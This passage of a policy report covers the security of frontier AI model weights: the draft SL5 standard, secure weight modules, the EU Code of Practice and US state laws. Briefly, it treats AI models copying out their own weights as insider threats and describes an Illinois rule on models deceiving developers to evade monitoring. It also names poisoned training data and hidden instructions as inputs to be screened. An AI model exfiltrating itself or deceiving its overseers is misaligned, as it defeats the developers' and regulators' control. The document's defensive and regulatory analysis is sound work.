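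The four-month lag depends partly on how easy frontier models are to copy. If distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, stopping it would lengthen the lag and make stolen weights more valuable. If they keep up mainly through their own research, stopping distillation would change little.

Anthropic takes the first view. According to RTVI, it said in May 2026 that blocking covert distillation would secure an American advantage for the next year or even two. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, goes further, saying companies that distil American models "can never get ahead of us". His claim is plausible for a student model that only imitates, but less so for one also trained with reinforcement learning.

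The administration's claims have conflicting implications for the value of guarding weights. Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the match is only apparent, distillation is a poor substitute for the weights, and the real lag is longer than four months. A real match would make distillation a serious strategic problem but leave less reason to steal the weights of a released model.

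Developers and the government tightened access during 2026, including through the American restrictions of June, so later measurements of the lag may help test Anthropic's view. A longer lag would support it, although export controls and changes in research could also lengthen the lag. If the lag stayed near four months despite much less distillation, that would suggest Chinese developers had needed Claude's answers less than Anthropic thought.

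### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 an industry letter supported open weights. Price and independence are part of the case for them. A company can run an open-weight model on its own machines, keep its data private and adapt the model without asking permission. Broadband Breakfast reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has gained American users, some of whom find it cheaper and more efficient than the leading American models.

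Open weights can also help defenders. Hugging Face, an American company, used an open-weight model from Z.ai to investigate the American AI agents involved in the July break-in. Z.ai is one of the companies that American agencies accuse of malicious distillation in the advisory.

Advocates of guarding weights reply that publication cannot be reversed and gives the model to everyone, including people who could never have stolen it. A terrorist group that could not break into even an SL2 system could download the published weights. Anthropic argues that the danger multiplies when a company distils an American model without its safeguards and then publishes the result.

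Both sides can be right about different models. Publishing a model adds little risk if it is no more dangerous than those already available, but the first model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon would add a great deal. A developer could therefore publish most models and hold back the few that introduce a new danger until defenders have had time to prepare, though this works only if other developers also wait.

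The US government cannot easily make Chinese developers delay releasing open-weight models. If it restricted only American open-weight models, users who wanted open weights would have to rely more on Chinese ones. Those users could remove unwanted refusals, but they could not reliably find a hidden behaviour planted during training.

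## The draft standard for Security Level 5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting a developer's internal models from the most capable states. It mainly considers a developer close to fully automating AI research. Such a company would gain more from using its models internally than from selling access to them, so it would lose less by cutting them off from the outside world.

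The draft standard takes its name, and the attacker it defends against, from Security Level 5, the top of RAND's scale. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier. Lisa Thiergart leads the group with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said the group had around 40 people. By the time of the draft, about 100 people worked on the technical side alone, including security engineers from frontier developers and specialists from government. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of security and a deputy head at Anthropic, but include a note that the people listed do not necessarily endorse everything in the document.

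### Filling in the government's blanks

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each control is a requirement, and many leave details for each organization to specify. An overlay specifies such details for a particular use and adds guidance. For example, one control requires organizations to choose locations for access control vestibules, which are pairs of interlocking doors that stop one person from following another inside. The SL5 overlay requires vestibules at every entrance to and exit from the areas that hold protected information.

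Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay because high-security organizations already use the catalogue and an overlay shows only what is new. But nobody can build an SL5 system from the draft alone, which covers 43 controls. The full version is meant to build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that hold secret information.

NIST has not adopted the draft. At a workshop on AI data centres in July, NIST (2026) scheduled Thiergart's presentation alongside a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI. The workshop was part of NIST's work on data-centre standards, which the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for. A few days later, NIST released a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, in which Guo and Tomlinson (2026) compare AI data centres with traditional supercomputers and look for gaps in their security.

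NIST is also writing its own SP 800-53 overlays for AI, now called Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. According to NIST, organizations may adopt as many or as few of these suggestions as they like. With several voluntary documents to choose from, a developer could pick the least demanding and still claim to follow a standard.

### Why buildings, chips and people come first

The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. A company can change its login rules or cut the number of people with access in six months, but it cannot build a shielded data centre that quickly. The first version of the standard therefore covers only measures that developers have to start years in advance.

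The buildings follow the American government's construction rules for rooms where officials handle its most sensitive intelligence. The draft calls the protected areas Red Zones. Each has unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, soundproofing and alarms. The draft bans wireless devices there and allows windows only where safety codes require them. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a nearby spy could use to reconstruct data. Racks that process the most sensitive models need a second layer of shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, or ten-billionfold. Such shielding is much easier to build into a new data centre than to add to one full of running machines.

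Chip makers have to design security features into a chip before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. If getting from early design to a working data centre takes three years, a developer that wants secure chips in 2029 has to ask for them in 2026. A developer that waits until it has a dangerous model would have to use whatever chips were already on sale.

Screening staff also takes time. The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to custody of the weights at level 5. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for government clearances, and investigators interview candidates for the top two levels, along with their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. That is less frequent than the six-monthly screening in RAND's SL3 benchmark,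 although the draft adds continuous monitoring between checks.

Developers could take some useful measures now, without waiting for new buildings or chips, though these would not stop a leading state. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends stronger access controls on checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. It also recommends isolating the networks that administrators use to manage servers remotely.

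### The ten control families

SP 800-53 groups its controls into families. The draft uses ten of them.

| Family | Controls | What the draft asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Two people approve sensitive commands; outside data waits for screening |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software runs beside the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | AI chips prove their identity and settings before they exchange data |
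| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Escorts, interlocking doors, shielding against stray signals |
| Program management | 1 | A team that looks for insider threats |
| Personnel security | 3 | Sensitivity levels, screening, stricter agreements for more sensitive jobs |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Security features in chip contracts, shielded racks, testing of what suppliers build |
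| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Records of suppliers, inspection of parts, protection against tampering and counterfeits |
| System and communications protection | 11 | No outside connections, limits on outgoing data, encryption, isolated chips |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Signed code, and harmful AI inputs treated as malicious software |

These numbers are a poor measure of how much the draft contributes in each area. Acquisition and supply chain together have 14 controls, but ten of these mostly refer readers to NIST's general guidance on suppliers. The draft's most original parts concern the network and the chips.

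The draft places Weight Enclaves inside a wider SL5 network. The wider network has no connection to the outside world but can link several sites, including offices in San Francisco. The enclaves hold the sensitive models and the machines that need direct access to them, and each enclave has to fit in one building.

### What the controls ask of researchers

An intruder who can run a program beside the weights can use it to copy them. Enclave machines therefore run only software that the company has tested, approved and signed. The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclaves, in which researchers type a few lines, look at the result and try again. If each attempt took ten minutes, a researcher could make 48 in an eight-hour day, but fewer than four if each first had to wait two hours for approval. Submitting many variants at once would recover some of the lost time. Researchers who study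 the inside of models would be affected most, because their work needs direct access to the weights. Experiments that AI models design and run themselves can take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments that allow unreviewed code.

A technician with a good reason to be in the server room could plant a device or remove a drive. To prevent this, the draft requires two authorized people to be present in a Red Zone at all times. Anyone without sensitivity level 5, including staff at level 4, also needs a level 5 escort throughout, and the company logs what they do. These rules may be hard to run, because every place from which staff can use the SL5 network has to be in a Red Zone. The company would have to either give most of its researchers level 5, which the draft intends for custodians of the weights, or hire many escorts.

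The weights also have to be unencrypted inside an AI chip while it calculates. An attacker who takes over the host, the ordinary computer that sends the chip its work, may be able to read them from the chip's memory. The draft requires chips that control access to their own memory and block the host from reading it, even if the attacker has administrator access. Data stay encrypted until they are inside the chip, which encrypts the results again before the host can reach them. Engineers could no longer inspect the chip's memory from the host, a common way of finding faults.

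Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not meet this requirement because their memory isolation depends on a protected area in the host's processor. Current chips also cannot prevent an attacker from leaking data through a series of approved operations, each harmless by itself. One remedy is to allow only larger blocks of operations that someone has checked as a whole. A researcher who invents a new operation would then have to wait for a check before using it.

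Incoming data can be as dangerous as outgoing data, because an attacker may have poisoned a training set or hidden instructions in code. The draft requires all outside data to stay in a physically separate staging area until automated filters have checked it. People then review what the filters flag. If filters flagged one token in a thousand in a training set of 10 trillion tokens, reviewers would face about 7.5 billion words. At 250 words a minute, 250 people would need a year to read them all. The draft allows the company to review a sample instead. It also acknowledges that no available filter is good enough against a sophisticated attacker, so this control partly depends on research that may not succeed.

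### Limiting outgoing data

The draft's last line of defence is a cap on how fast data can leave an enclave. It is meant to slow an intruder who has beaten every other measure and is sending the weights out unnoticed. As in RAND's SL4 benchmark, special hardware enforces the cap.

The time T that a thief needs depends on the number of parameters P (another word for weights), the bits b that store each one, and the rate r of the connection in bits per second:

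T = P × b / r

One trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up two terabytes. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy the weights out at that size and after compressing each parameter to 4 bits, which usually makes the model somewhat worse but still useful.

| Outgoing rate | 16 bits (2 TB) | 4 bits (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
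| 5 kilobits per second | About 100 years | About 25 years |

The lowest rate roughly matches RAND's suggested limit of 1 per cent of the weights' size per year. Thiergart and colleagues leave each developer to choose a limit that suits its models and the attackers it faces. At one megabit per second, a theft takes long enough that the company has a good chance of noticing it, but only if someone is monitoring for it.

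At four bytes per token, the same rate would let about 31,000 tokens leave the enclave each second, or 2.7 billion a day. That is more than enough for a research group reading its models' answers. The draft suggests ways to send out even less, such as removing the models' reasoning from answers before they leave the enclave, or sending out only an experiment's plan for a weaker model outside to carry out.

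The cap makes it much harder to train one model at several sites, because the sites have to exchange gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights. There is one correction for each weight, so a full set at 16 bits each is also two terabytes and would take 185 days to send at one megabit per second. Under the draft, couriers would have to use encrypted drives to carry anything that exceeds the cap. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some training could work with one exchange a day. They also ask whether a well-encrypted network link might be safe enough to make couriers unnecessary.

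A cap on outbound data gives little protection to a model sold as a public service. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out about four terabytes of text, twice the size of the model, at an average of 370 megabits per second. A cap loose enough to let those answers through would also let the whole model out in about 12 hours. The draft acknowledges that its method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and it avoids the problem by keeping public services off the SL5 network.

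A developer that sells access would have to limit particular links instead of the total. Administrator links and links to the stored weights carry no customer traffic, so their outgoing limits can be very low. The links that carry answers can have a separate limit for each server. If 10,000 servers shared the trillion tokens equally, each would send out 400 megabytes a day, and a thief who controlled one server would need nearly 14 years to send out the uncompressed model. Controlling all 10,000 would cut that to half a day. The limits therefore help only if breaking into one server does not make it easy to break into the rest, which is difficult to ensure when they all run the same software. Counting the tokens that each request should produce, and blocking anything extra, would make the theft harder still.

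### Secure weight modules

A chip that had no way to release the weights would remove much of the need for such limits. Gekker and colleagues propose a device of this kind, the secure weight module, in their research agenda of July 2026. It develops the idea behind the sealed device in RAND's SL5 benchmark and would work roughly like this:

1. The developer checks a cryptographic proof that the module is genuine and correctly set up, then loads the encrypted weights.
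2. The module keeps them in a store that accepts data only once.
3. A customer's request goes into separate memory. Fixed circuits combine it with the weights to produce the answer, and the module has no command for copying the weights.
4. An independent monitor on the chip raises an alarm if the module performs any other operation.
5. Only the answer leaves. If someone opens or attacks the casing, the module erases its secrets.

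Confidential computing on ordinary chips relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions for an attacker to misuse. It might be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that certain leaks are impossible. Such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary processor.

A secure weight module would have to hold something close to a full AI chip, whereas the module that banks use to guard cryptographic keys contains a fairly simple circuit. Leading firms estimate that developing casings that resist state attackers would take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Gekker and colleagues want the module to be less than 10 per cent slower than an ordinary chip. If it were 10 per cent slower, a company would need about 111 modules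 to do the work of 100 chips.

A module with fixed circuits can run a finished model but cannot train one, and researchers could not use it to study the weights. It might also become obsolete if developers adopted a new kind of model that needed different operations. The draft standard's main case, automated research, involves a lot of training, so the module would protect only part of that work.

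The module would not prevent distillation either. It could make distillation harder by returning less information with each answer or adding small random errors, but this would make the product worse for customers. Someone must also hold the keys that control which modules may run a model, and with today's confidential computing this is usually the chip maker. A government that helped pay for the modules might want some control over the keys.

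### Nevo's national sprint

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo proposes that the American government pay for much of this work before any developer needs it. Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, wants the White House to coordinate a five-part programme lasting two to three years.

| Area | Main agencies | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Software | NSA, CISA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Search AI companies' code for flaws, rewrite the weak parts and prove that critical parts are correct |
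| Hardware | DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the Commerce Department | Fund secure chips, share the government's anti-tamper methods, trace where components come from |
| Personnel | CISA and the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency | Design screening for sensitive jobs and give staff a way to report threats |
| Facilities | CAISI, the Defense and Energy Departments | Study, test and build SL5 data centres |
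| Joint operations | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA | Attack AI systems every quarter to test them, and share intelligence about real attackers |

The facilities would come in stages. After a feasibility study, the government would pay for small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. These sites could hold a model whose developer discovered that it was dangerous only after training it. Full-scale data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and private partners would help run them, as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

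Nevo calls the aim optionality, meaning the country would have the tools ready without having to use them at once. He argues that preparing the tools does not slow AI progress. This is mostly right for the early stages, since a study or a pilot site takes nothing away from researchers. It is less convincing for the later stages, because security engineers who can design for SL5 are scarce and a government that had spent tens of billions on secure data centres would be under pressure to fill them.

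Companies cannot buy an equivalent to these test attacks, because no commercial firm can fully imitate a leading state. American law bars the CIA from internal-security functions, so any role it had in testing American companies this way, even with their consent, would need clear limits.

### Feasibility and lost research speed

Experts disagree about how long SL5 will take. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a developer could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, and SL5 in five years or more with government support. Starting from July 2026, a developer would reach SL5 in mid-2031 at the earliest, at least a year and a half after the Task Force's target. In 2024, RAND also estimated about five years, which pointed to 2029, but developers have not come close to SL5 since then. Reviewers still place OpenAI and Anthropic around SL3.

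It is unclear whether the measures would work. The draft raises the questions of whether a private company can vet staff well enough without the government's powers, and how it could monitor them under the privacy laws of states such as California and Illinois. It is also unsettled how the screening would apply to foreign citizens. The government accredits its own secure rooms, but a company's own chief security officer would certify its Red Zones, and would have a reason to overlook a fault if the company were waiting to start a training run.

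The draft does not estimate how much its rules would slow research. Aschenbrenner guessed that a country could keep its secrets while working at 90 per cent of full speed, but nobody has tested this under SL5 rules. The pilot sites in Nevo's plan would be a good place to measure the slowdown, by comparing two similar teams doing the same work, one under the rules and one without them.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels from weights to methods. At the top two levels, a company would have to split projects among people who cannot see one another's work, and restrict their travel and conversations. The researchers expect this to reduce productivity more than the equivalent protection for weights, and suggest that a developer could choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. For a company that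 is automating AI research, though, this would leave exposed the knowledge that the SL5 draft is also meant to protect.

### Who should pay

Much of the benefit of SL5 goes to the public, so a subsidy could make it worthwhile for a company. If a measure costs $500 million and saves the company $300 million on average, a subsidy of just over $200 million would be enough. But only the company knows how much a theft would cost it, and it has an incentive to understate that amount.

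Gekker and colleagues list other ways to share the burden. The government could offer tax relief, promise to buy from companies that reach a verified security level, or protect them from some lawsuits. It could also require every major developer to have the same level of security. A requirement costs taxpayers less than a subsidy, but requiring SL5 would be hard to justify while nobody can achieve it.

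If the secure data centres cost $30 billion, that would be a large sum for a security programme but only 6 per cent of the $500 billion announced for Stargate. Companies that can raise that much could pay for their own guards, fences and staff checks, which protect their business in any case. Public funding is easier to justify for research on sealed chips and attack-resistant casings, because every developer could use the results and no single company has enough reason to pay for it.

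Whoever pays will also want some control. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the buildings where companies ran their most valuable models, and its agencies would help decide who could enter. This is close to the joint venture that Aschenbrenner predicted. If a company had nowhere else secure enough to run its models, it would be in a weak position to object to how officials used them.

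## Security duties in the EU Code of Practice and US state laws

The European Union and three American states have laws on the security of model weights. In the EU, a code of practice lists the attackers a developer should be able to stop and the measures it should take. California, New York and Illinois mainly require large developers to publish their own security plan and follow it. No law requires a developer to reach SL5 or any other level on RAND's scale.

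### The EU Code's security chapter

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models to protect the models, and the infrastructure that holds them, adequately against cyberattack, but it does not define "adequately". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns this duty into commitments that companies can choose to sign. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting as independent experts appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive.

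The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who wrote the chapter say they intended it for about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years.

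A company that signs the Code must set a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The Code defines non-state external threats as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, with major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. This is almost exactly RAND's description of a crime syndicate, except that RAND gives the budget in dollars.

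The final Code mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance against which a company can compare its security. The third draft apparently went further. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for companies' policies, links to an older version that was based on that draft and called for security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals". The final Code still covers the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop but drops the level itself.

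The Code counts senior managers, researchers, industrial spies who get hired, and AI models that copy out their own weights as insiders. Anthropic has signed the Code, but its ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. The company may therefore have to convince the AI Office, which supervises these models within the European Commission, that its defences are still adequate.

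The Code does not list states among the attackers, but it also requires signatories to consider "other expected threat actors" in light of what their models can do. A developer whose model is unusually good at hacking would find it hard to argue that a foreign intelligence service is not an expected threat actor. The Code gives no guidance on how strong a state attacker to plan for.

An appendix lists measures for meeting the Security Goal. The table groups those that matter most for weights.

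| Purpose | Measures |
|---|---|
| Keep track of copies | A register of every device and place that stores the weights |
| Stop copying | Alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage; limits on the output of software that can reach them |
| Make a stolen file useless | Strong encryption in storage and transit, with the keys in a protected chip; confidential computing "as appropriate" |
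| Control people | Background checks for anyone who might get access; a review of access rights at least every six months; tests of staff integrity |
| Contain models | Isolated environments for running them; checks of training data for tampering |
| Find weaknesses | Test attacks, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and outside reviews if the company lacks expertise |

Most of the listed measures resemble RAND's benchmarks for SL2 and SL3, although RAND requires confidential computing only from SL4. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim, but it must justify the change in a report to the AI Office. The report, due when the company releases the model, also sets out the Security Goal and all the security measures.

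The security commitment ends when a company publishes or deletes the weights. It also does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. With open-weight models about four months behind the frontier, many frontier models could lose this protection within half a year of release. This exemption makes sense for preventing misuse but less for protecting trade secrets, because the stolen file may still reveal how the developer designs its models. The Code also doesn't explain how to compare a model that is worse at mathematics than the best open-weight model but better at hacking.

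### What the Commission can enforce

Companies must comply with the Act, but signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to do so. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company may show in other ways that it complies. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the rules began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

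To fine a company for poor security, the Commission would have to show that the company's security was inadequate under the Act, not merely that it broke the Code. A signatory that had skipped a measure without adopting an alternative would struggle to contest that claim.

The Commission's power over a model that never reaches customers is less clear. The Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market. The Code covers a model's development before that point, but some models never reach the market, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

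### Three state laws with one template

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its final form in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The three laws share the same basic structure and thresholds, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI supports this approach as the basis for a national standard and calls it "reverse federalism".

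The state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Only a handful of models exceed the state threshold so far, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The laws also apply to developers based elsewhere if people in these states can use their models.

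Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have a duty concerning weights. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording appears in California's law, according to Mayer Brown (2025), and in New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses it too, and also requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. None of this wording sets a minimum level of security.

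A start-up could train a frontier model with investors' money and earn too little for this duty to apply, though its weights would be just as useful to a thief. The New York law also exempts companies that only host other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A cloud provider that stores a copy of the weights therefore has no duty of its own under that law, although the developer's framework could cover the copy.

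"Unreleased model weights" could mean the weights of a model that is not yet on sale, or any weights that the developer has not published for download. The difference matters for models like Claude, which is on sale but whose weights are private. Illinois lawmakers defined "model weight" but not "unreleased". The broader meaning fits the laws' purpose better, since a developer still needs to protect the weights after it starts selling access to the model. On either reading, the laws cover the weights of a model that only employees can use.

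The duty to report incidents is much narrower. Under California's SB 53, unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Illinois has the same condition. New York probably does too, because the final version of its RAISE Act adopted some of California's key definitions (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

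New York lawmakers had considered a broader definition of an incident. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, which appears to describe the law before its amendment, reports that compromised weights counted as an incident if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

| | EU Code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
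|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on weights | Adequate security; the Code lists attackers and measures | Publish and follow a security plan | Publish and follow a security plan | Publish and follow a security plan |
| Unreleased models | Yes, if the company later places them on the EU market; otherwise unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is theft alone reportable? | Yes, under the Code | No, someone must be hurt | Probably not | No, someone must be hurt |
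| Deadline for reporting an incident | Five days for stolen weights | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Independent audit | Security reviews where appropriate | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
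| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; security plans and audits from January 2028 |

The 72-hour reporting period may start at different points in Illinois and New York. In Illinois, it starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's governor, in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), describes a period that starts when the developer determines that one has occurred. A company that investigated for two weeks before making that determination could report much later under the governor's description than under the Illinois rule.

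### One theft under all four regimes

Suppose a researcher at a large American developer copies the weights of an unreleased model to a personal drive in early 2029, when all these rules apply. The company has signed the Code and plans to sell the model in Europe. The researcher had permission to work with the weights but not to take them.

Under the Code, the company should already have checked the researcher's background, encrypted the weights and limited the number of people with access. It should also have received an alert when the weights reached an unmanaged device. Without such an alert or an equivalent, it would have broken its commitment even if no one stole anything.

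Under the state laws, failing to install alerts was a violation only if the company had promised them in its own plan. In Illinois, an independent auditor would have compared the company's practice with its plan. If the plan included alerts, the auditor might have discovered before the theft that they were missing.

The company discovers the copy on 5 March. The Code requires it to send the AI Office a first report by 10 March, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The researcher's permission makes it unclear whether this counts as exfiltration, which the Code defines as access or transfer by the model itself or an "unauthorised actor". But the Code requires companies to interpret its terms in light of its purpose, and it expressly treats hostile employees as a threat, so the company should report.

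It does not have to report the theft to Illinois or California, because nobody has been hurt, and probably not to New York either. Now suppose a buyer uses the model to attack a hospital, a patient dies, and the company has established the connection by 1 June. Its reports are then due as follows:

- Illinois and New York by 4 June
- the AI Office, for the death, by 11 June
- California by 16 June

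Officials in California and Illinois would first learn of the theft almost three months after the company discovered it, too late to warn hospitals or help recover the drive before anyone sold its contents.

The result could differ if the model had copied itself out. In Illinois, a model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident even if no one is injured, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company might then have to report the incident to Illinois within 72 hours, but not the same theft by an employee.

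### From licences to published plans

Some earlier proposals would have given the government more control. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the US Senate that a new agency license the most powerful models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body the same year. Such a body could set a minimum standard for security by refusing licences to companies that fell short of it, but Congress did not create one.

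California's SB 1047, from 2024, would have gone further than SB 53, though it was not a licensing law. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required risk assessments overseen by a new Frontier Model Division. It also would have required reasonable cybersecurity protections before training began, which would have let a court decide whether a company had done enough. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, returned with SB 53 after a state report that emphasized transparency.

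New York also softened its law. The original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final law lowered these maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

### Published plans or a minimum

The case for published plans is that lawmakers do not know which security measures will work in three years, but developers can update a plan as attacks change. Illinois requires developers to review their plans every year and publish any material change and its justification within 30 days.

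But the same flexibility lets a company legally lower its own standard, provided it explains why. It can also discourage ambitious promises, because a developer that carries out nine of ten promised measures has broken the law, while one that promises only three and carries them out has complied, even if its weights are much easier to steal. The penalties are too small to change many decisions about security. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the smallest covered company's revenue, and a serious security programme can cost hundreds of times as much as the fine.

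Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois approach to securities law, in which companies disclose the facts and the public judges them. Disclosure works less well for model theft, because investors can read a company's disclosures and decide not to buy its shares, but a hospital attacked with a stolen model never chose to deal with the developer. Readers also cannot easily judge a security plan, because the laws let developers redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

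Audits in Illinois partly solve this problem because the auditor can read the unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent. However, the auditor checks whether the developer does what it promised, so a developer with a weak plan can pass.

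A legal minimum would stop companies from promising too little, but it could become outdated. The Code's list of measures includes particular login and encryption methods that engineers may replace. Its description of attackers may hold up better. Ten professionals with €1 million can do more each year as AI tools improve, so a company that has to stop them must keep improving its security too. But the minimum will fall behind if the AI Office assumes the skills of ten hackers in 2025 and doesn't take new tools into account. The experts who wrote the chapter wanted regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

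A high minimum standard could also be impossible to meet or to check. No developer could yet comply with a law that required SL5. Enforcing even SL3 would require regulators to have skilled inspectors with access to the companies' systems. In 2025 the Code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

Some security disclosures can help attackers more than others. A thief who learns that a bandwidth limit covers only one of two data centres can target the other. The fact that a company plans for criminals but not for states is of little use, since a capable state would assume it anyway. A law could therefore require companies to publish which attackers they aim to stop, while only the regulator and auditors see the measures. The Code already separates the Security Goal from the measures, but it requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where this helps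 to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Confidential reports create their own risk because the AI Office may end up with detailed security descriptions from every leading developer. That would make it a shared point of failure, much like Hugging Face. Illinois reduces this risk by letting developers require that auditors read documents on site and take no notes or copies.

The state laws' gap on reporting theft would be easier to close than their gap on minimum security. Lawmakers could remove the condition that someone must be hurt and require a confidential report whenever someone steals a frontier model's weights. Illinois already exempts incident reports from its freedom-of-information law.

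A federal law could make some of these state duties redundant. Illinois lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard, but only if that standard requires incident reporting and independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

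## The US executive order and export directive of June 2026

State laws leave each developer to choose its own security plan. In June 2026 the federal government intervened more directly in who may use the most capable models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to show new models to the government before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it cut off all users of both models.

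### A voluntary preview

Trump was due to sign a stricter order in May. That draft asked for access to models 90 days before release, according to PPC Land, and he postponed it after objections from industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Fortune (2026) reported that he told journalists he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed asks for access up to 30 days before release.

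The official text of Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to set up the preview:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability.
2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner.
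4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order adds that nothing in this section authorizes a compulsory licence for new models.

The NSA protects the government's classified systems and breaks into foreign ones, and these two main jobs can conflict. A model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for both, so the agency may want to keep secret a flaw that the software's owner would want to repair. The order puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that will check such flaws and distribute repairs, in consultation with the NSA and others.

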